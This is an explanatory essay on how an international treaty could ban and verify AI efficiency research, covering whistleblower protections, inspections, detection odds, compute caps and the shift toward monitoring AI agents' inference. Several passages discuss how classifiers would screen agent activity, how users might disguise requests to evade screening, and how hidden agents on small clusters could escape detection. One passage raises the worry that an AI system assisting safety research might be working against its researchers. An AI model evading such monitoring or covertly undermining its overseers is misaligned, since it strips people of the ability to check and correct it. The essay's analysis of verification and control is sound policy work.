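Article X protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including violations of the research prohibitions. This covers employees, contractors, officials and suppliers. States may not retaliate against whistleblowers or their families, confidentiality agreements can't prevent them from reporting, and other states must offer them asylum. International nuclear safeguards have no such protection, so nuclear whistleblowers must rely on domestic law.

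The draft doesn't include payments for whistleblowers, because Scher and colleagues thought states might see this as paying their citizens to defect. Scher was more favourable to the idea in his 2026 paper, where he cites the American securities regulator, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

States can also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, but no country has to accept more than twenty inspections a year. The council can approve an inspection only by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft takes as its model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the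 council vote against it, though no state has ever requested one. The consensus requirement is probably the most important rule in Article X to change.

The whitelist check on training runs above 10^22 FLOP would also help to expose secret research, though perhaps long after it took place. Scher considers this kind of review especially valuable. Researchers working covertly with a few chips would eventually want to train on large clusters, which are the ones inspectors can watch.

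### How many people inspectors would have to watch

Scher and colleagues are hopeful about Article IX partly because few people work at the frontier of AI. To estimate how many, they added up the contributors listed for six models, which ranged from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, and got 2,708. They rounded this up to about 5,000 because Anthropic and xAI don't publish such lists. Their belief that only hundreds of people are critical rests largely on an interview with David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge compute budget.

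The table also gives their estimates for wider groups. The last column assumes that everyone has one interview a year and that a pair of officials, one American and one Chinese, can interview 200 people a year.

| Group | Size | Basis | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers thought critical | Hundreds | One manager's estimate | About 5 |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models | 50 |
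| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | None given | 700 |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Staff numbers at ten companies | 10,000 |
| People with basic AI knowledge | Millions to tens of millions | Users of websites and an online course | 100,000 for every 10 million people |

Interviewing 5,000 people a year would be easy, and 70,000 would be possible. The United States already vets around four million people for security clearances, though they consent to it in return for a job. Nobody could interview everyone who has taken an online course in machine learning.

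The smaller groups leave out people who could do efficiency research. Luan was talking about people who can build a whole frontier model, but someone can invent a better optimiser without that ability. Muon, for example, came from a public contest. Scher's 2026 paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate, which seems more realistic than 5,000. Even that figure leaves out students who enter the field after the treaty begins. Article IX would cover them only if they worked close to a restricted topic and the authorities knew it.

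### Four kinds of project

Nobody has tried any of these measures on AI research, so the entries below are judgements.

| Measure | Most likely to detect | Most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | A company team | A disciplined state project, or people nobody thought to interview |
| Employment tracking | A state project that recruits known experts | Newcomers and spare-time work |
| Embedded auditors | A company team | Work outside the company |
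| Whistleblowers | Any project with many staff | One or two people who agree with each other |
| National intelligence | A state project with a large data centre | A small group, or work on paper |
| Challenge inspections | Undeclared chips at a suspected site | Any project without a known site |
| Code checks above 10^22 FLOP | A new method in a monitored run | The discovery itself, and its use on hidden chips |
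| Channel for accidental discoveries | An honest researcher's result, even on paper | Anyone who wants to keep it secret |

A large state project would need experts, chips and electricity, and Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would notice it. Size also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n members reports it is then 1 − 0.99^n, or about 5% for five people, 40% for fifty and 99% for five hundred. Real members aren't independent, since a state would choose people it trusted and watch them closely. Scher considers data centres that the authorities don't know about the hardest problem, because a state could use them for both research and training without submitting any code for review.

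A company team is much easier to watch, because the company is known and mostly obeys the law. Twelve of the 28 measures in Scher's paper are for declared organisations like this. One is to have an AI system read all the company's code and alert inspectors only to possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to ensure that the system received all the code and that nobody could fool it. Another is to make researchers register their plans in advance, so that nobody could do restricted work and then plead ignorance. A third is to require regular declarations from at least five employees in different divisions. This is inexpensive but, as Scher says, wouldn't stop a competent adversary.

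With a company, judging the work is often the harder task, because Article VIII has no test for telling controlled from prohibited research. Auditors could watch an engineer make a product cheaper to run and still disagree about whether the same change would make training more efficient.

**A few people with common hardware** are the biggest gap in verification. Barnett found that about half of past innovations took no more computing power than eight H100s, and Scher calls a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. Some violators would reveal themselves by publishing, perhaps out of conviction, and inspectors could watch for new papers, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does in nuclear science. But a treaty would depend mostly on deterrence to stop people who kept their work secret.

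Even a ban that inspectors could barely verify might slow progress considerably through deterrence. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because investors would leave and most researchers would obey. He calls the figure speculative. If the growth rate of efficiency fell in proportion to effort, annual efficiency gains would drop from 3× to between 1.01× and 1.12×. If it fell only with the square root of effort, they would drop to between 1.12× and 1.42×. However, any research that continued would be secret and possibly concentrated in one state.

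A theoretical result on paper leaves nothing for an inspector to find except notes, so most of the measures wouldn't detect it. A treaty probably shouldn't try to, since most ideas for better training fail when tested. Scher notes that practitioners see many methods succeed in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones. Testing an idea takes chips, and using it on a large model takes more. The code checks would therefore protect against this kind of result better than interviews would, as long as anyone testing or using it had to use monitored chips.

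### False alarms and clean reports

When violations are rare, even an accurate check flags mostly innocent people. Suppose ten of 5,000 researchers are breaking the rules, and an interview raises suspicion about 80% of violators and 5% of everyone else. It would flag eight violators and about 250 innocent people, so only 3% of those flagged would be guilty. With 70,000 researchers and the same ten violators, it would flag about 3,500 innocent people. Scher would add polygraphs to the screening, though he concedes that scientists haven't shown them to be reliable. He argues that a weak signal can still justify further investigation, which is true if the authorities are able to investigate thousands of people.

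False alarms about organisations would be harder to settle. A company's model might improve because its engineers had found a better way to prompt it, which the draft allows, or because they had trained it with a prohibited method. Testing would show that the model had improved but not which of these was the cause. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests responding to ambiguous evidence in steps: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause in the use of the chips, and partial penalties. The MIRI draft also starts by seeking clarification, requiring an accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

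Article XII of the draft permits cyberattacks and military strikes, as a last resort, against a state when credible evidence indicates that it is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, including in breach of Article VIII. Satellite photographs can support an accusation about a data centre, but an accusation about research would depend more on informants and intercepted messages, which other governments can't easily check. Drafters could require evidence of undeclared chips or a prohibited training run before any use of force, which would greatly reduce the danger of a war over a mistaken report about an algorithm.

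A report that inspectors found nothing is hard to interpret too. Suppose one government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a secret project, and inspections would detect such a project 90% of the time. After a year with no findings, the chance falls to about 2%:

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.02

If inspections would detect the project only 10% of the time, a year of inspections that find nothing lowers the chance that it exists from 20% to just 18%. Repeating them helps little if they miss the project for the same reason every year. Baker and colleagues add that a verification regime is roughly as good as its weakest part, because a rational violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of discovery. For a research ban, the weakest part is probably detecting small groups.

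Governments might not accept a report of no violations even when it is correct. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles of banned weapons when the United States and Britain invaded the following March. Later searches found no stockpiles either. Scher cites a 2004 British review, which was mainly about the intelligence on Iraq, for the methods that intelligence services use to find secret weapons programmes.

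### Nuclear material and biological knowledge

Nuclear inspectors can account for the material needed to build a bomb, so it matters less who knows how a bomb works. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes a large plant that leaves traces. The IAEA can weigh the material, seal its containers and film the rooms where it is stored. Scher and colleagues report that the agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals across over 700 facilities.

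Even so, the agency depends on intelligence from its members to find sites that a state hasn't declared, and on the state to let it in. When it demanded a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, the North Koreans refused and announced that they would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Biological research is much harder to inspect. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous organism from a tiny sample, and the same equipment and skills are used to make vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 relies on voluntary declarations and has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

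The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a secret weapons programme. Western governments suspected this but learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. By then the programme was about fifteen years old and employed tens of thousands of people. If 10,000 of them understood its purpose, that is one defector per 150,000 person-years. At that rate, a project of five hundred people would have a 0.3% chance of exposure each year, compared with 99% in the earlier calculation. Article X might do better, because Soviet citizens could rarely leave the country and no treaty promised them asylum. It would still be unwise to count on a leak from a closed state.

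For verification purposes, efficiency research is closer to biology than to nuclear engineering, and in one way it is harder to verify than biology, because an algorithm leaves no organism to sample. But using an algorithm on a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. A treaty therefore has a fair chance of verifying compliance at that stage, but a poor chance of verifying it during the earlier research. This is a reason to judge Articles IV and IX together, and to spend most of the inspection budget on chips.

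### What 2026 changed

The MIRI draft's plan for monitoring chips relies on its drafters' judgement in August 2025 that existing AI systems could contribute little to creating superintelligence. If that were right, inspectors could let companies run those systems without worrying much about what they were used for, but the assumption looks less safe now.

In June 2026 Scher wrote that the leading companies were working to automate the labour of their own engineers and researchers, though people remained important. He expects AI to do substantially more of this work within the next several years. He thinks that by the time an agreement came into force, AI systems would probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it.

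That is a forecast, and Scher gives no measurement of how much of the work AI systems already do. He also acknowledges that nobody has publicly established how much a compute shortage slows frontier research. If experiments are the main constraint, a country with few chips would gain much less from having many AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own).

Efficiency research may be easier to automate than most research, because a computer can check whether a new method reaches the same loss with less compute. A secret project aimed only at developing a better optimiser might therefore be able to rely on AI agents before such agents could handle AI research in general.

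### From watching people to watching inference

If AI agents do most of the work, a secret project needs fewer people. In the earlier calculation, cutting the staff from five hundred to fifty lowers the yearly chance of a leak from 99% to 40%, and with a staff of five the chance is 5%. Interviews and employment records also become less useful when fewer people are involved. Scher expects that hidden research, which now requires both compute and experts, will eventually require only compute. A list of 5,000 names would then reveal little about how much research a country could do.

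Inspectors would instead have to know what AI systems were working on. The draft isn't designed for this, because its chip monitoring is meant mainly to tell training from inference, for example by limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data, which makes large training runs impractical but still allows inference. An agent that designs a better training method is doing inference, so its work would look like permitted use.

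The limit of sixteen unmonitored chips doesn't help much either, because the drafters chose it to slow down training and it is far too loose to prevent inference. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with 30 billion active parameters needs 6 × 10^10 FLOP per token. Sixteen H100s working at a tenth of their peak speed could produce about 26,000 tokens a second, enough for roughly 500 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. However, nobody has shown that a model of that size can do useful research unaided.

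On monitored chips, an automated classifier could scan users' prompts, the model's answers and its tool use, and flag restricted research. AI companies already screen for other misuse this way. Scher expects it would be fairly easy to screen for AI research too, but hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening covers everything. Users might also disguise their requests. Closely monitoring AI agents raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring researchers, though the same classifier would also scan ordinary customers' messages.

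Confidential computing might ease the privacy problem. This hardware feature lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and learn only the result, such as whether a company has complied. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it with Anthropic for confidential safety tests. Baker and colleagues expect attackers to be able to break current versions. They also designed their whole framework for activities involving thousands of chips, so a few dozen agents on a small cluster would be below that scale.

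A treaty could also try to keep capable models away from unmonitored chips. Scher suggests letting chips run only approved models, and requiring new models to have at most 5% computer code in their training data and to score low on tests of AI research. He admits that nobody can yet establish an upper bound on what a model can do. These rules also come too late for any model whose parameters are already public. The longer governments wait, the more capable those public models will be when the treaty starts, which is one reason Scher gave in his 2025 talk for acting early.

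Agents still have to test their ideas, and experiments may be easier to detect than reasoning. On a hidden cluster of sixteen chips, experiments would take up computing time that could be used to run agents. On monitored chips, inspectors could look for the experiments directly, whether a person or an AI system had designed them. Scher proposes classifying each job by signs such as its power draw and memory use. He says this would work well for a simple rule, such as a ban on all new training, but that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be harder to enforce this way.

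## Deciding whether the restriction is worth its costs

A ban on efficiency research would be hard to verify and would need wide powers to enforce. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement has other drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They think a race to superintelligence would be worse. But a drafter also has to compare the ban with treaties that cap compute without banning efficiency research.

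### Five packages

The table compares five treaties, each starting with a cap of 10^24 FLOP. It shows how much the effective compute of a legal run would grow over time, assuming that algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year when research is unrestricted.

| Package | Gain after five years | Years to a tenfold gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap alone | 243× | 2.1 | Weakens soonest |
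| Cap falling 3× a year | None | Never | Inspectors must eventually monitor home computers |
| Cap with prohibited research | 1.7–5.7× | 6.6–21 | Limits on inquiry, and checks on people |
| Cap with classified research | 243× for cleared teams, 7.6× for others | 2.1 and 5.7 | Governments hold a secret lead |
| Cap with a tenfold cut in compute for experiments | 9× | 5.2 | Less research of every kind, including safety research |

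The table leaves out hidden chips, which is the only reason the falling cap looks perfect. To match the cap, the limit on unmonitored hardware would have to fall below the power of some gaming graphics cards within five years.

The figures for prohibited research assume that a ban cuts efficiency research effort to a tenth, the less optimistic end of Scher's guess. The range depends on whether progress slows in proportion to effort or only with its square root. If Article VIII kept its present wording and small gains alone kept improving efficiency by 1.5× a year, the five-year gain would be 7.6×, the same as the table assumes for outsiders under classification.

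The last row uses an estimate by forecasters, based partly on interviews with researchers, that ten times as much compute for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive. A tenfold cut in that compute would slow progress from 3× a year to 3^(1/2.5), or about 1.55×. The equation that Whitfill and colleagues used gives a similar rate for a milder rule. If a treaty froze research compute at its present level, and β = 1, efficiency would improve 6.5-fold in five years, or about 1.45× a year.

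The timing of a freeze may matter as much as its size. In one forecasting model, stopping all growth in training and experiment compute at the start of 2027 delays the full automation of coding from 2030 to 2039. Stopping it two years later delays automation by only about a year.

A limit on experiments has a practical advantage over a research ban, because inspectors can count chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. At that rate, 15,000 of every million H100s would stay hidden, enough to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 19 hours if someone gathered them in one place. But these hidden chips would support far less research than the chips that companies use openly.

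The estimate comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It recommends Plan A, a policy of letting data centres grow while trying to slow algorithmic progress. One person who worked on the scenario prefers a version called Plan A*, which heavily restricts the supply of compute and lets research continue at the resulting slower pace. He thinks this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. His judgement is informal, but it fits the evidence that many algorithmic improvements depend on scale.

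A compute limit wouldn't stop a discovery that needs few experiments, and the transformer needed very few. A research ban probably wouldn't stop one either. For routine progress, the limit seems to achieve much of what a ban would, while intruding far less on researchers.

### Freedom of inquiry

Scher and colleagues hope the ban would do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI." Many AI researchers outside the frontier companies study data, optimisers or the inner workings of networks, and couldn't be sure a project was legal until the Research Controls division ruled on it. A cautious university would keep its staff from doing even legal research if it seemed close to what was banned. The draft's exemptions for named applications help people working on drug discovery more than those working on general methods. Quick, published rulings would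 limit the chilling effect more than further qualifying the wording of Article VIII.

Restricting publication also makes it harder for outsiders to judge what companies are doing. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader wanted criminal penalties for spreading new methods, security clearances for researchers, and Chinese officials stationed in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. He pointed out that Google had given away the transformer. One of the scenario's authors replied that such limits would probably damage public understanding of AI risks and of companies' safety claims, but might be acceptable if governments were willing and someone found a way to reduce the harm.

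Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to classification. Lawfare says the two countries would adopt "tremendous transparency" about AI research to prevent a race. Another reader of AI Futures Project's scenario raised a problem with sharing methods between the two governments but keeping them secret from everyone else. If both governments learned of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, each could use it on hidden chips without the other knowing.

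Transparency has a drawback under a compute cap, because anyone with a few chips can use a published method. Transparency works only if the treaty also slows discovery.

### Surveillance and the concentration of power

A government that enforces a research ban needs to know who can do the research, where they work and what they are working on. It could also use these records to control scientists for other reasons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest multilateral controls, narrow legal authority and transparency. They mainly argue that the alternative is worse. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in existence.

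Critics of strict chip controls object to the comparison with nuclear inspections, which supporters often use to make the controls sound ordinary. A government can control uranium without monitoring the people who use nuclear electricity. AI chips do many kinds of ordinary work, and critics say nobody has found a way to detect only the dangerous uses without invading other users' privacy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* similarly argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the nuclear analogy encourages false hopes of controlling its spread.

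The MIRI reply is more persuasive the closer superintelligence is. If a company were a year or two from building it, registering a few thousand researchers would be a small burden. If it were thirty years away, people would live under the controls for decades to prevent something that might not have happened in that time. The reply also compares the full agreement with no agreement, but a cap with limits on experiments would also stop a company from racing ahead, and officials would need to know much less about individual researchers.

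### What cheaper AI is worth

Efficiency research weakens a compute cap, but it also makes AI cheaper to train. A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars. On H100s running at full speed and drawing 700 watts each, the chips alone use roughly 200 megawatt-hours of electricity. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the same result would cost about $37,000 and use about 7 megawatt-hours after three years. A small laboratory, or a university in a poor country, could then train a model it now has to rent.

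*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 Hyperdimensional article by the policy analyst Dean Ball, gives an example of efficiency gains in running models. About a year after the original GPT-4 appeared, Cohere released an open model that outperformed it with roughly an eighteenth of the parameters. Models small enough to run on a phone don't need a data centre and can keep a user's messages private. Cheaper AI doesn't guarantee lower energy use overall, since people may use more of it.

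The largest possible loss is in medicine. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a long delay would mean that many people die of diseases that could have been cured.

Scher and colleagues answer that people could keep using existing models, that specialised medical research would remain legal, and that countries joining the agreement could get access to AI infrastructure. This would preserve a lot, but poorer countries would depend on facilities supervised by two powers with vetoes, and everyone would lose whatever a more capable general model would have discovered. Much of that last loss would remain without the research ban, because it comes from the cap itself. The ban does harm mainly by keeping permitted AI expensive. Drafters could reduce that harm by clearly exempting methods that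 only make models cheaper to run, but this would also make hidden AI agents cheaper.

### Harm to safety research

Some people who favour slowing AI down still oppose a ban on research because they think safety work needs capable models, both to run experiments on and to use as assistants. A ban might also drive away money and talent. On this view, ten extra years with old models could be less useful for safety than five with better ones.

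Scher and colleagues don't trust AI systems to make AI safe. Early systems may be too weak for the task, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to use. Researchers would also have to know that the system helping them wasn't working against them. These are good reasons not to rely on automated safety research, but they don't show that it is useless.

Safety researchers may be able to learn more from existing models than critics assume. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes right and wrong in building AI. If so, safety researchers would lose little in the first years of a ban, but their losses would grow as the old models became less like the systems people hoped to build. Small safety groups that train their own models would also lose access to more efficient training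 methods. If the treaty limited experiments, its technical body could reserve some compute for safety work, which would be easier than deciding whether each safety paper contains a forbidden idea.

### Whether a lasting ban has to become harsher

Opponents of a long pause have argued since 2023 that governments could sustain it only by enforcing it more and more strictly. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a treaty made chips ten times more expensive, better hardware alone would cancel the effect in seven to ten years. With algorithms also improving 3× a year, the effect would be cancelled in about twenty months.

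They also see no reason for the compute needed to reach a given capability to stop falling at a safe level. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has estimated that 10^15 operations a second is probably enough to match the human brain. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at that rate a brain performs roughly 10^24 operations by age thirty, the same number as the proposed cap. The comparison leaves out evolution, which did much of the brain's learning in advance, so it doesn't show that anyone could train such a system from scratch with 10^24 FLOP. But it gives some reason to doubt that the cap will stay safe permanently.

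Countries would also have a strong incentive to cheat. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, even though a tax haven gains much less than a country might gain from being the only one with advanced AI. Opponents conclude that a ban lasting decades would probably need something like a world government with police powers over chips and publications, and that this kind of policing could continue after the ban ended.

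A temporary ban might also last longer than planned. In 2011 Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. Nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe, so governments might never find a good moment to lift a ban. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the one they propose, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend), expert consensus on the methods, and a globally monitored project to continue development. None of these conditions has a measurable threshold, so either veto power could keep the ban in place by saying that the evidence fell short.

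Supporters of a halt disagree about how strict it would have to be. Some think people could in principle train superintelligence on a laptop, so controls as light as nuclear inspections could delay it by valuable years but not by centuries. Others think such controls could last a century or more if governments also stopped progress in chips and algorithms. They suggest that AI chips costing over $1,000 should run only approved programs, as phones and game consoles already do. Their critics reply that no law requires phones to work that way, and that people can still buy unrestricted computers.

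A rough calculation shows why the two groups disagree. Suppose a future laptop performs 10^15 operations a second and a future training cluster performs 10^23. For the laptop to match the cluster, algorithms would have to become 10^8 times more efficient. That would take 17 years if efficiency improved 3× a year, 45 years at 1.5× and about 160 years at 1.12×. A mild, lasting regime therefore depends on the research ban working and on laptops not getting much faster.

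The nuclear precedent is ambiguous. Scientists can generally study and publish on new lasers that might one day make uranium enrichment easier, but the authorities take an interest when someone tries to build a working system. A supporter of the milder view proposed treating AI the same way, leaving theory unrestricted but having officials visit researchers who published a method that doubled training efficiency. He was about 85% confident that stopping large industrial investment would be enough. The Muon optimiser is evidence against that, though Moonshot still needed an industrial cluster to use it in a large model.

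### What happens when the cap goes

Suppose researchers make their methods 3 times more efficient each year under a fixed cap. After five years, the methods are 3^5, or 243, times more efficient. If the parties then lift the cap, a developer that repeats the largest pre-treaty run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, gets 243 times the effective compute of the original run. It also gets 500 times the effective compute of the best model that was legal the day before, because the run uses 500 times as much compute as the cap allowed. Critics call this sudden jump an overhang.

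Without a treaty, effective compute would have grown even more over those five years, but gradually. People would have had a chance to notice problems with each model before the next one arrived.

The actual jump might be smaller at first, because developers would have tuned their methods for runs of 10^24 FLOP, and some of those methods would fail at 500 times that size. Methods that save more compute in larger runs would make the jump larger.

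A research ban as effective as the one in the table would shrink the 243-fold gain to between 1.7-fold and 5.7-fold, but the 500-fold jump from using more chips would remain. Critics also argue that untested ideas would accumulate under a ban, because researchers would keep thinking and would test their best ideas as soon as the law allowed. A state with a secret programme would start ahead of everyone else. Fear of the jump would give governments another reason never to lift the ban.

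The obvious remedy, raising the cap slowly, works if the treaty ends by agreement but not if it collapses. If the cap rose fourfold a year, as training runs did before it, a 500-fold increase would take about four and a half years. Scher and colleagues recognise that a country with a large stock of chips could break out quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might force it to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but would also end most AI services. They chose to keep the chips. Given that choice, limiting new chip production would add more safety than a stricter Article VIII, at least against a sudden collapse. Plan A's growing data centres would increase the part of the overhang that comes from chips.

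### If a few years are enough

The case for banning research is weaker if the treaty only has to provide a temporary delay. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time to improve alignment. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but want an agreement that could last for decades in case the problem is hard.

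A fixed cap could plausibly provide those few years. At the central rates estimated earlier, 10× a year up to the level of existing models and 3× a year beyond it, a capped developer would match the largest pre-treaty model in 2.7 years and surpass it tenfold in almost five. If efficiency improved only 3× a year throughout, the developer would reach those two points after 5.7 and 7.8 years. The time gained depends far more on which countries join. The MIRI team estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years.

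Someone who thinks five years would be enough could leave out the research ban and start with a falling cap and limits on experiments. The parties could add restrictions later if supervised runs showed efficiency improving much faster than 3× a year. If they waited, though, a sudden advance could spread before they acted, and they couldn't make anyone forget it. This risk is the best argument for having at least the power to restrict research from the start.

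### Compute as the wrong target

Dean Ball argues that regulation based on training compute conflicts with the economics of AI. American law regulates banks more strictly as they grow, but banks want to grow anyway. Compute is a cost, so AI companies already try to use less of it, and a threshold gives them one more reason. Export controls give Chinese developers a further reason. Ball thinks regulators must either keep raising a threshold, so that it covers only the largest companies, or leave it unchanged, so that it eventually covers much of the industry.

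Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) develop the criticism in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They note that OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, but almost certainly used too little training compute to reach California's proposed threshold. They also ask what counts as training, since a developer might use an old model to write the training text for a new one or to invent a more efficient design. This question matters even more under a ban, because if the old model's compute doesn't count towards the new model's total, a developer could stay below the cap by doing most of the computing beforehand.

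Their alternative is to regulate companies instead of models, for instance those that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. Rules could then cover how a company handles new algorithmic secrets, which a compute threshold can't detect. This would suit reporting and safety duties for the five to ten American companies they have in mind. A spending threshold wouldn't replace a cap, because efficiency gains weaken it too. If a capability costs a billion dollars today and the cost falls 3× a year, it will cost about $4 million in five years, and a company that spends too little to be covered by the rules could afford it.

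*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, defends thresholds as a first filter. Testing every new model directly for dangerous capabilities would be expensive and would hurt start-ups most. Spending and user numbers track performance less closely than compute does, and regulators can often measure alternatives to compute only after a model is released. If reasoning models weaken the link between training compute and capability, the law can also count compute used for reinforcement learning or inference.

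Transformer deliberately leaves open whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long run, and says compute alone should never decide whether a company may release a model. The article therefore supports a reporting threshold, not a ban. The better defence of a treaty cap is that inspectors can check compliance before anyone trains the model, which they can't do with a rule based on capabilities. Ball's point about incentives still holds, but it helps the MIRI team's case, because if a cap makes efficiency more valuable, progress under the treaty may be faster than the rate measured beforehand.

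### What companies and governments asked for in 2026

In his September essay, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. According to the Indian Express, he proposed three steps: companies would admit permanent outside evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress," and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said this did not mean halting training or technical progress. A limit on the rate of progress could restrain efficiency research if every improvement in capability counted toward it, but he didn't propose banning any method. A company could also comply by using its better methods to cut costs.

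Alberto describes the reactions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had already drawn attention to safety by resigning. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed Amodei, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Anthropic had separately asked for tighter controls on Chinese laboratories' access to compute and for action against distillation of American models. Limiting distillation would slow Chinese laboratories' efforts to catch up, but a shortage of chips gives Chinese researchers more reason to look for efficient methods.

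*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei's November 2026 follow-up, proposes five principles for legislation and stresses how carefully companies train, test and safeguard their models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi notes that Amodei presents these principles as a minimum. Thezvi considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate."

Governments asked for less than a restriction on efficiency research. In September, Reuters reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but this agreement does not restrict research. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres. That would slow the growth of compute, including compute for experiments, but researchers could still get more out of existing chips.

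Proposals from outside government and the companies came closer to Article VIII. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence by slowing the research timeline, and Plan A includes efforts to slow algorithmic progress. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed thresholds for automated AI research. A company that exceeded one would have incentives to move staff and compute to new applications or to making automated research safer. IFP says capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. But if the thresholds counted AI agents' work on training methods, they could slow efficiency research without forbidding anyone to study or publish it.
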